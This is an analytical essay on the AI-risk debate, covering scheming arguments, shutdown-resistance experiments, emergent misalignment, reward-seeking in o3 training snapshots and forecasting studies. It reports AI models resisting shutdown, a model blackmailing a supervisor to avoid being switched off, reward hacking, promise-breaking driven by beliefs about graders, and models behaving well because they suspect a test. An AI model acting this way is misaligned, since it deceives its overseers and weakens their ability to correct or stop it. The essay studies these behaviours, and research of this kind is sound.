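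Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely. Elsewhere the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If we list only "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a 50% chance. Belrose raises the same problem with the claim that the space of possible minds is enormously broad, and asks how anybody has found a non-arbitrary way to measure it.

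One answer to the parody is that we should count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers instead of the behaviours they produce. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and a simple rule may result from far more settings than a complicated one does, so good generalisation is no longer surprising. Critics of counting can accept this improvement because it replaces an assumption of equal chances with facts about how training works. But it doesn't tell us how likely scheming is until somebody estimates what share of the settings produce schemers.

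Carlsmith defends the hazy version with an analogy. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. If we then find out that Bob once went golfing in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about his taste in food. Similarly, learning that training avoids memorisers doesn't show that it avoids schemers.

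Networks' success on new examples is also weaker evidence against scheming than it looks, because a schemer would also do well on new examples that resembled the training examples and gave it no opportunity to gain power. Still, Carlsmith's restaurant analogy makes the count seem more useful than it is. We have some idea how people choose restaurants, and most towns don't have many restaurants that nobody visits, but we don't know whether training would ever find most of the possible scheming goals.

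A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are a thousand scheming goals for every acceptable one. If training is ten times as likely to find a particular acceptable goal as a particular scheming one, the chance of a schemer is 99%. If it is ten thousand times as likely, the chance is only 9%, even though the number of goals is the same. Arguing that most ways of weighting the goals would favour schemers has the same flaw as counting goals, because it assumes that the weightings are equally likely.

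Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is a set of goals to count. In their view, a "goal" is usually a convenient description of what a system does, not a separate part inside it. They imagine hospital software that generates surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that if it searched through more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in its scoring system, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever without operating on anybody. It wouldn't start blackmailing the managers. This is a good reason not to assume that harder search produces schemers, although such plans would still harm patients. Carlsmith replies that some goals do explain behaviour. Somebody buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI system that plans as people do could have goals in the same sense.

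Belrose and Pope conclude that once we reject the principle of indifference, there is very little reason to worry about scheming. That goes too far, because Carlsmith has other arguments that depend on the path training takes. For example, a model might pick up a goal that happened to correlate with good performance, come to understand that it is in training, and then do what training rewards to protect that goal. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation. Discrediting the counting argument should lower an estimate like this to the extent that it relied on counting, but it doesn't provide a new estimate.

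### From counting goals to studying training

The mathematics has greatly narrowed the disagreement. It is now hard to deny that extra power is useful to an idealised agent when it gives up nothing to get it, or that such an agent will often keep its options open. It is also hard to argue that catastrophe follows merely from our not knowing a machine's goals, because no theorem here shows that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. That conclusion requires assumptions about which goals AI systems will have, how strongly they will hold them, and what opportunities they will get.

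Turner and colleagues count permutations of rewards, Gallow and Tarsney draw desires at random, and the argument about schemers rests on a count of goals that fit good behaviour. All three need a justification for treating the possibilities as equally likely, or for weighting them some other way. For real AI systems, the right weights are the probabilities that training will produce each kind of goal. Thorstad's confidence that a superintelligence would learn better values is also a claim about those probabilities, so he needs evidence for it as much as the people he criticises do.

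Researchers can estimate some of these probabilities directly. They could train several hundred small agents on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and then put them in a new situation where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different choices. Instead of assuming equal chances, they could use the proportion of agents that made each choice, and track how it changes in larger models. Observations of models that resist shutdown or pursue reward for its own sake are already evidence of this kind. The method would work less well for schemers, which might recognise the test and behave well.

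## Experiments on AI systems, and what they cannot reach

The power-seeking theorems and the counts of possible goals do not establish which goals training produces. Researchers now study that question in experiments on real language models. These experiments bear on three intuitions in particular: that trained systems will resist being shut down, that training a system for one thing teaches it only that thing, and that a system trained with rewards comes to pursue reward itself.

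### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Someone who accepts instrumental convergence should expect a capable system with an unfinished task to try to stay in operation, whatever the task is. LeCun and Zador should expect it to stop when told, because nothing in its history gave it an urge to survive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested this in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

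Thorstad (2026) reports the rates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The last row of the table comes from a separate study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

| What the researchers told the models | How often the models resisted |
|---|---|
| Only that a shutdown was coming | 88% to 95% in the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) |
| To comply with shutdown requests | 0% in GPT-5, 2% in o3, 72% in Grok 4 |
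| To comply even if this interfered with the task | 67% in Grok 4 |
| That complying came before any other instruction | 2% in Grok 4 |
| The same, and how to carry out the shutdown | 0% in three leading models |

The high rates in the first row are fairly easy to explain, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think anyone would object if they did. The DeepMind team also tried telling the models that they had to shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system with a survival instinct should resist this harder than an unexplained interruption, but resistance disappeared completely. So the results fit a conflict between two instructions better than a fear of being switched off.

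These results are less comforting than that suggests. The three most capable models resisted most, as a worried person would expect, although a weaker model may comply only because it does not notice an alternative. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after three increasingly firm instructions. If a company ran a system like that a million times a day, it would resist in 20,000 of those runs.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too, unless developers intervene. But he disputes the further claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons. The models would have caused no harm in the test by carrying on. The test was one study of one task. Most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky.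 The resistance went away when the instructions were clearer.

The first reason is the best, because a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a system might finish a maths problem against orders and still stop when lives were at stake. But this reason holds only if the system cares about something that the catastrophe would destroy, which is the point in dispute. The third reason applies only to the later rows of the table, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 before anyone told them not to. The fourth assumes that the people giving the order know that it must be clear.

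Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose the agent values the outcome of continuing to run at 10 and the outcome of shutting down at 4. If leaving the button alone gives a 50% chance of shutdown and interfering cuts this to 10%, leaving it alone has an expected value of 7 and interfering has an expected value of 9.4. Thornley proves, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, that an agent with such a preference will reliably interfere.

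One of those assumptions is that the agent does not care about the interference as such. If the agent loses 3 points for tampering with the button, interfering is worth only 6.4, so it leaves the button alone. A related possibility is that an agent's preferences depend on what it has been asked to do. Thorstad's example is his dog, who likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. The theorem is still useful because developers can learn from it what they have to train into a system. It is less clear whether they can do so without making the system much less useful, and Thorstad thinks that many of the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance.

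The test resembles real use in that people give models long tasks on a computer, with instructions that turn out to conflict. But an operator who wants to stop a model ordinarily ends the process without asking the model to cooperate. Schlatter and colleagues measured how willing the models were to stop, and an unwilling model becomes dangerous only when it can also prevent the operator from stopping it.

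### Lessons from signing chimpanzees

The best-known story about shutdown is an anecdote and doesn't measure how often models resist being shut down. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was going to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

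Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and colleagues think this field should be wary of such stories. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her admirers thought she had invented a word, but she may just have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the teachers had often made the relevant signs just before Nim did.

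Summerfield and colleagues see the same three faults in the ape research and in research on scheming: researchers were too quick to attribute human traits, relied on striking anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count as success or failure. The story about the affair is open to all three criticisms. The emails contained little besides a threat to the model and leverage it could use in response, and words such as "blackmail" suggest a motive that a transcript can't establish. A model trained on millions of stories might continue this one in the obvious way without caring whether it was switched off.

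A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay replies that when researchers do produce a worrying behaviour, people dismiss the set-up as a toy or say that the researchers induced it, although the aim was only to show that such behaviour is plausible. The complaint is partly fair, because one good example is enough to refute the claim that no language model would ever threaten a person to avoid being shut down. But one example provides very little evidence about how often models would do it, or why.

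The motive also matters less than it did with the chimpanzees. If Nim was copying his teachers, he was not using language, but a model's threatening email still reaches its recipient even if the model was playing a part. Predicting when a model will send another one, however, requires knowing what prompted the first.

Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can make identical copies of a model, change one thing in each, and run them thousands of times. The shutdown test shows how much this helps, since a reader who saw only the first row of the table would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

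### When a narrow lesson spreads

Developers often correct a model's faults one at a time, which makes most sense if each correction changes only the behaviour it is meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have much wider effects. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by giving harmful advice. It did this about a fifth of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did.

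In a second version of the examples, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the assistant supplied the same sort of code. A model trained on these did not turn nasty, so learning to write bad code was not enough to cause the change. A natural explanation is that the first set of examples taught the model that it was the kind of assistant that quietly harms the people it is helping, and that it applied this everywhere.

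Training the model to write insecure code also changed its behavior in other ways, which contradicts the view that training teaches only what it targets. It is less clear which side of the larger dispute this result supports. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict what motives training will produce, and few people would have predicted this. But the model behaved like a film villain rather than developing some strange new motive.

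Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems have "alien drives", and as evidence they list six kinds of bad behaviour in current models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, including the Grok example, since Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent machines that are morally similar to them.

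They are right that the list gives little support to the word "alien". But a commenter below their essay replies that the word was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent would also have preferences that other people don't share, and so would also be likely to cause a disaster. Emergent misalignment makes this reply more pressing, since the models learned human vices from human text, and a small amount of further training was enough to bring them out.

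A company might easily reward cheating by accident, because automatic tests of code have loopholes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about ways of cheating, then trained them on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. The models cheated, and they also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. This is much closer to deployment than Betley's experiment, since no sensible company would train a model on thousands of examples of secret sabotage. However, the researchers had made the cheating easier for the models to discover than it would normally be.

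Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy that reduces the gap between what developers seem to want and what training rewards, for example by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that models treated this way can still generalise badly. One follow-up they cite, by Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026), found that common remedies can leave the misalignment in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tested the model without the trigger would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

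Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behavior in others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training models to behave well in realistic scenarios, for example by being truthful and accepting correction, led to broad improvements on other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with public data and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subject areas that the training had not covered, and its good behavior held up better when a prompt told it to play a bad character. The results were much weaker with other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

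So the intuition that training teaches only its target is false as a general rule. Both faults and good behaviour can spread beyond what was trained. Optimists can no longer assume that a fault will stay contained, nor can pessimists assume that training for good behaviour only teaches a model to perform well on the questions asked. Nobody has a rule for predicting, before a model is trained, how far a given lesson will spread.

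### Pursuing the grade

Most of the strongest models now go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. People have long worried that such a model will end up caring about the score. Turner replies that a trained system need not want reward at all.

This question is different from whether models cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which is working out what would score highly and acting on it. A boat in a racing game was reward-hacking when it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but its controller had no representation of reward. A model can also do what its designers want for a reason they would not like. If it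 decides not to rig a coding test because a grader would probably notice, it is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks high grades and a model that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model was taught about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on different sets. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the users prefer single ones. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and checked which quotation marks they used. If each copy uses the marks it was taught the grader prefers, the model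 is seeking reward.

An earlier version of the experiment, with only one authority in the documents, did not work. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European Union law requires a certain style. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law. Setting two authorities against each other removes most of the ambiguity about whom a model is trying to please. The researchers checked the improved method on three models, trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right target, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

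They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken at different stages before any safety training. Over fourteen kinds of coding task, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. There was much less change when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law. The grader's growing influence is therefore hard to explain just by later snapshots absorbing documents better, or thinking for longer and so remembering them more often. Either of those should have increased the model's response to every authority.

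Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers ran a version about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
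|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly seventy. This showed that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. The documents did not make it dishonest, since it had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of them. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

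Turner's point still holds in one sense, since the early snapshot had also been through some reinforcement learning and showed much less reward-seeking. Training may or may not produce reward-seeking, but it is no longer just a theoretical possibility. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. In a version of GPT-OSS, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

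These results call for caution because the evidence about change during training comes from one run of one family of models, and the public never used these snapshots. The tasks were mostly short, and nobody knows whether reading several thousand documents about graders changes a model in other ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo may not seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents a good deal before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents did not have their intended effect.

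A theory of why some traits spread would help in deciding which models to worry about. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows one from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes at each step by the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 11.8% after one round, about half after twelve, and more than 90% after twenty-five. A trait can spread this way even if it doesn't earn the reward itself, as long as it appears more often in attempts that do well. In the paper's simulations, such traits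 rose or fell much as the equation predicts.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to add a reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. A habit that suits one kind of task is rewarded only on that task, whereas considering what the grader will reward helps on nearly all of them. If a thousand rounds of training are spread over ten kinds of task, each specialized habit gets a hundred rounds of practice. With a thousand kinds of task, each gets only one round, while thinking about the grader can still be practiced in all thousand. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

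In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a more general framework of this kind, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces. It breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it, and they have checked it on several real training set-ups. They say they want to give people common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. The counting argument about schemers lacked something like this, because it had no good way to weight the possible goals. The framework shows what one would have to measure to get those weights for a future system, but it does not supply them.

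A reward-seeker with an honest and competent grader behaves rather well, as the 9% shows. These results do not by themselves imply a machine that seizes the world to control its own score, which Højmark and colleagues mention as the extreme case. Problems arise when the grader can be fooled, or when the model thinks that nobody is grading. Tests of good behaviour also become hard to trust, since a reward-seeker would behave well when tested. Some models already treat the experiment itself as a test. When the researchers simply stated the conflict in a prompt, one model decided that it was a trap and picked the option it thought the evaluators would approve of.

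### From these systems to stronger ones

Barnett and colleagues think that the worried side has protected itself from evidence. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, and call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this shows little, because companies kept training the models until they acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be plotting to poison everyone, a suspicion that no amount of baking could disprove.

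The commenter who complained that people dismiss worrying experiments as toys also gives the obvious defence. Some kinds of behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and a sound argument that they will appear is still sound even if nobody has seen them yet. The logic is correct, since a claim can be true even if, like the one-try premise, it can't be checked safely in advance. But anyone who makes this defence has to explain why the argument is sound. For most of the arguments in this dispute, the explanation depends on a claim about how training works, which people can test on existing models.

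The colleague's cookies help show how much evidence friendly behaviour provides. Suppose a model with bad goals would pass a given test of good behaviour 95% of the time, and a model with good goals would pass 99% of the time. One pass would barely change the odds that the model has bad goals. A hundred passes would cut those odds by a factor of about sixty if the tests were independent. But if the model passes because it understands that people are watching, it will pass all hundred for the same reason, and the last ninety-nine add almost no evidence. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about why people bake for each other. The experiments are meant to give us similar knowledge about models, and the results on reward-seeking are a reason not to assume that the tests are independent.

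If the blackmail and the flattery count in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, however, a model that passed the same tests cleanly would have to count at least slightly against it. They could fairly say that misbehaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour, because training discourages misbehaviour, but not that good behaviour is no evidence at all. The same standard applies to Barnett and colleagues' optimism about gradual repairs, because every successful repair so far also fits the worried view.

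Barnett and colleagues accept that the most plausible future risks have precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward-hacking, so the work on o3 bears directly on their position. If reward-seeking keeps growing as companies do more reinforcement learning, developers will have been iterating on the model's apparent behaviour while the reason behind it got worse.

A model may also be safe for now only because it is weak. The risk that a model causes a catastrophe on purpose is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 20% and 1%. The risk is then 0.2%, which most people would call low. If the next model has the same motives but a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 10%. A judgment that a model is safe because it would probably fail therefore has to be made again for every new model. The judgment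 might last if it were based on the model being unlikely to try, but nobody knows how to establish that.

Confidence in today's models need not extend to later ones. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. If he had to trust the considered values of either Claude 3 Opus or an average human, he would find it a close call but probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models, so good results on current ones will do little to reassure him.

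*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that Apollo Research was making tests of current models its second priority, because researchers can't use them to predict what the next generation will do. The organisation would rather study how behaviour changes as models become more aware of their situation and as reinforcement learning moves to longer tasks. If somebody fits a curve to the o3 snapshots and predicts what the next model will do, researchers can test the prediction on that model when it arrives and learn something even if it is wrong. But the trend may break when a model first has a real chance of getting away with misbehaviour.

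Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and before that worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, does not expect research to close this gap soon enough. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without claiming precision. He thinks several basic disputes about the future of AI will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. Since people will have to act without the answers, he wants them to pause AI development now.

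Unsettled questions don't by themselves justify even odds, for the same reason that the principle of indifference fails. Irving has other grounds, about what AI systems will be able to do and want and how people will respond, and his 50% estimate depends on all of them. His point about timing would apply just as well at 5%. A sceptic could accept that point and still think the drawbacks of a pause are too great, but can't reasonably ask for proof that would arrive only with the catastrophe.

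## Opponents working together to find what would change their minds

People often draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. When some leading models resisted being shut down, a worried reader could see an early sign of danger, while Thorstad attributed much of the resistance to unclear instructions. Neither had said in advance what a given result would mean. Opponents who design a test together have to agree on that before they see any results.

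### Designing a test with an opponent

Kahneman recommended *adversarial collaboration* as an improvement on the usual exchange between scientists of a published result, a criticism and a reply. The opponents first write down what they disagree about and what each predicts. They then design a study both consider fair. Before running it, they agree on how to analyse the data and commit to publishing whatever they find. A neutral arbiter settles arguments about the design and keeps the work moving.

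Isch, Tetlock and Clark (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. Most found the projects harder than ordinary research but thought the results were better, and 27 would do it again. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey probably missed the worst failures.

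The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit, taught an informal relative of this method, called *double crux*, at its workshops. Each person looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. They compare these beliefs until they find one that matters to both, and then investigate it together. Suppose Ann wants a company to release a new model and Ben does not. Ann would change her mind if the company's tests missed serious faults, and Ben would change his if the tests caught nearly all of them. They can then plant some faults in a test model and see how many the company's tests catch. This only works if they have correctly identified their reasons. Ben might still object after the tests do well, for example, because his real reason was that he distrusts the company.

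Few people's views on AI risk depend entirely on one belief. More often, the answer to a question would move someone's estimate of the risk from, say, 20% to 30%, so researchers need a way to tell a strong crux from a weak one.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

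The organisers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. All eleven had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the institute ran in 2022, and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. The search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

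Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition, which can include a future where people survive but have permanently lost control.

The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for worry, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes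 each, and four that they spent about an hour on.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a point about the evidence, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

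Ignorance of the arguments was probably not the main problem, though some readers of the 2022 tournament had suspected that the superforecasters didn't know them. At the end of this study, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's lists for the sceptics closely matched the sceptics' own, and the sceptics summarised the case for worry equally well, including the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the pressure on companies to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

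The groups also disagreed when the question included disasters short of extinction. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptical group a median of 1%.

### Scoring a crux

A good crux has to be informative and reasonably uncertain. Learning that AI had killed a million people would alarm almost anybody, but someone who thinks this has a one in a thousand chance of happening by 2030 doesn't expect to learn much from waiting to see whether it does.

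Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, gives a certain crux a 30% chance of coming true, and would move to 40% if it did. A's estimates are consistent only if the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%. A must therefore move to about 11.4% if the crux turns out false, because 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 11.4 ≈ 20. B puts the risk at 0.1%, gives the crux a 5% chance, and would move to 1% if it came true. By the same reasoning, B would fall to about 0.05% if it turned out false.

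Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux for one person by how far it would move that person's belief on average. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the crux. The score is

P(*C*) × D[P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)] + P(not *C*) × D[P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)]

where D[*q*, *p*] = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). D is zero if the belief stays the same, and it grows as the new belief *q* moves away from the old belief *p*. They then divide this by the score of a perfect crystal ball, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. The crux is worth about 10% of a crystal ball to A and slightly more to B. So it is an equally good question for both, even though A would move by many percentage points and B by less than one.

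Whether it would bring them closer together depends on how one measures disagreement.

| | Now | If the crux comes true | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | 20% | 40% | 11.4% |
| B's estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 39 | 11.4 |
| Ratio of A to B | 200 | 40 | 217 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' measure (now = 100) | 100 | 149 | 57 |

If the crux comes true, the gap in percentage points nearly doubles while the ratio falls to a fifth of its previous value. If the crux is false, the gap shrinks and the ratio grows. Percentage points matter more to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, since the expected harm is proportional to the probability. The ratio better reflects how differently two people judge the evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two measures by asking how much accuracy each person would gain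 from adopting the other's view if the other were right. This equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

To get an expected value, they also need one probability for the crux, so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives about 13% here. With that weighting, the crux is expected to remove 31% of the disagreement between A and B.

Nearly all of this comes from A. A should expect their own estimate to stay at 20% on average, but somebody who gives the crux only a 13% chance expects A to end up at about 15%. So the crux seems likely to produce agreement mainly because A expects something that probably won't happen. A crux can bring people's estimates closer even if each person has a consistent view and neither learns anything from the other's arguments.

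### The questions that came closest

None of the real cruxes was nearly as strong as this invented one. The table shows some of the better ones, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person's beliefs.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
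|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers spend a year in a declared war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
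| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find the abilities in the first row. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.2% and would hardly move either way. Yael starts at 22.9% and sees a 31.5% chance that METR will find these abilities. Yael would go up to 30.5% if it did and down to 19.4% if it didn't, so the gap would grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. On average, learning the answer would narrow their gap of nearly 23 points by about one point, or 5%. As with A and B, this is mostly because Yael would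 become less worried if METR didn't find the abilities.

Some other pairs would end up disagreeing more. A few concerned participants said they would be less worried if evaluators found these abilities, because the finding would show that the evaluations worked and might prompt governments to act.

Many popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their view at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, that the government had made companies test AI systems before deployment, or that researchers had published four examples of instrumental convergence in AI models. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered a great deal, but one participant said he would not update much on the four examples because such examples were easy to produce.

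Participants sometimes agreed that an event mattered but disagreed about what it would mean. Ten said they would be more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that very powerful AI had arrived, and others that people had learned to control it. People who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth may also disagree, without having noticed, about whether it would be a bad sign.

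Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers, who include Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates, the concerned group would become much less worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not move. Of all the questions for 2030, this one would widen the disagreement most. People who trust certain colleagues' reasoning may expect those colleagues to change their minds only for a good reason, so they are not necessarily just copying their friends.

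These conditional forecasts are also shaky. The concerned group answered a question about two increasingly deadly AI incidents twice, first in ten minutes and later in about an hour. Their median estimate of the risk if the incidents happened was 37% the first time, which implied that the incidents would make them much more worried, and 17% the second time, which implied that they would be less worried. In the longer version, one person answered 90% and another 6%. Nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind, and the measured strength of any crux depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

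### The next thousand years

The two groups' answers were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The bad outcomes included extinction, AI killing half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10.

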